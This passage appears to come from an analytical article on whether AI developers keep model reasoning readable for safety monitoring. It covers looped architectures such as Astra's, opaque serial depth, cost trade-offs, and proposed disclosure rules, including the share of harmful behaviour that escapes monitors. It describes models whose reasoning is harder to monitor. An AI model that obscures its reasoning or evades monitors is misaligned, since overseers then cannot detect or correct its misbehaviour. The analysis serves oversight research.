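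Some people at OpenAI doubt that keeping reasoning readable is worthwhile in the long run. Joshua Achiam argued that legible reasoning was always too fragile to be a foundation for safety and should not become a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool is worth keeping until something can replace it. A company that agreed with Achiam would presumably give up much less performance to keep reasoning readable.

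The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, "all else equal". That condition fails if a looped model is cheaper to run, and the Forum doesn't say how large a saving would justify switching to one.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese companies

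Google DeepMind's *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much computation an architecture allows between readable steps, and calculates upper limits for the company's open Gemma 3 models. Davies and Bearman quote the company as saying that its Gemini 4 Argon model is "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible and free of spontaneous attempts to obscure it. Unlike Astra, Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same length.

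Anthropic's record is mixed. It published the unflattering results about Mythos 5's dense reasoning, and it disclosed that errors had exposed some of that reasoning to training rewards, which OpenAI's rule is meant to prevent. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic would generally try to tell outside evaluators about an architecture if it was highly relevant to a risk assessment, but also worries about leaks.

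The evidence on Chinese companies comes more from their products than from stated policies. DeepSeek accepted slightly lower performance to keep R1's reasoning in one language, and it lets anyone read that reasoning in full. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also shows its full chain of thought, though publishing the reasoning doesn't commit either company to keeping it readable. ByteDance built the looped model Ouro, but publishing a looped research model is a much smaller step than using the design in a flagship product.

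### What users want, and what they pay for

Some customers want to read a model's reasoning because it helps them correct its mistakes. Suppose a model has to check ten files and keeps getting the last one wrong. If its reasoning shows that it reached its length limit after the ninth, the user can raise the limit or split up the job instead of guessing at the cause. A model with slightly lower test scores could therefore get more of a customer's work done if its reasoning is visible and clear.

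When Google hid the raw reasoning of its Gemini models, users on its developer forum called the change a "massive regression". One said they had to guess why the model had failed and got stuck in repetitive loops. Visible reasoning had been one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's main advantages over OpenAI's o1 and o3, according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues that businesses using AI in critical applications should have access to the full reasoning text.

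This demand evidently didn't outweigh the reasons for hiding the text. Google removed it despite the advantage, and OpenAI had hidden its models' reasoning from the start. Forum complaints come from the people who care most, and they don't show how many customers left or would pay more. A readable summary may be enough for many others. Customers who never see the original reasoning also can't reward a company for keeping it clear.

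Savings on computation are more certain because they apply to every request. A reader of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* estimates that one recent looped model runs about 30% faster than an ordinary model that uses the same number of parameters per token. At that speed, a company could handle the same traffic with about 77% of the machine time (1/1.3). A lower price would benefit even customers who never read a chain of thought.

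The strongest commercial demand for readable reasoning may come from developers themselves. OpenAI relies on it to study how its models behave outside training and to investigate incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI progresses. If he is right, a company that can't tell whether its agents are misbehaving will have to restrict what they do, which could cost it more than looping saves. This incentive would weaken if monitors that read a network's internal states became as good as those that read text.

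### Making the trade-off public

Outsiders learn about these decisions from leaks, short posts and what companies disclose in system cards. A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies wouldn't have to hand over their designs, because an outside evaluator could verify the figures by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false claims. Redwood Research also wants each company to publish a policy on how it will trade performance against monitorability.

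In November, Davies and Bearman proposed five disclosures:

- access for qualified outsiders to raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture
- a score for how easily a person can follow the reasoning
- results from several kinds of faithfulness test
- the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone

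Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish. All three fully disclose the last of the five items and partly disclose the other four. Davies and Bearman conclude that disclosing all five is feasible because at least one company has reported each item. For four of the items, though, their evidence is only partial reports. The companies also use different tests, so their scores are hard to compare.

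Disclosure might reduce the pressure to compete by giving each company some assurance that its rivals are also keeping their models' reasoning monitorable. But a company can still publish bad results and carry on. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that OpenAI did this with Astra, and that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

A binding commitment could restrict a model's architecture or require the model to pass monitorability tests. One participant in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* favours a rule about architecture, because it is hard to win an argument about safety once the model exists. By then the company has paid for the training run, and people who want to release the model can dispute every test. A rule about test results would not ban a looped model that turns out to be easy to monitor. But if a looped model fails the tests, going back to an ordinary architecture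 means paying for training again, so readable reasoning is much cheaper to choose before training.

### What one case can show about an industry

Astra is a counterexample to the claim that shared norms would stop any leading developer from releasing a model that is much harder to monitor, but it is weak evidence of how common such decisions will be. If three leading US developers were a random sample from a large industry and one of them had adopted looping, the 95% confidence interval for the industry-wide share would run from about 1% to 91%. The real companies also watch one another, so a second company that adopted looping might be copying OpenAI rather than providing independent evidence that the design is worthwhile.

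The public record is also lopsided, because a leak or release can reveal that a company has used an opaque design, but a company that tries one and abandons it may never say so. Even when such a decision becomes known, it shows that the company chose readability over performance only if it abandoned the design because it made monitoring harder. A developer might instead reject looping, for example, because it trains poorly.

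OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported that some of their newest models are, or may be, harder to monitor. Looping has been publicly linked only to Astra, so the wider pattern fits Pachocki's view that models need less written reasoning as they become more capable. If he is right, keeping an ordinary architecture would slow the loss of readable reasoning but not stop it, and developers might have to delay more capable models until they could monitor them. Pachocki has said he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, and that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.
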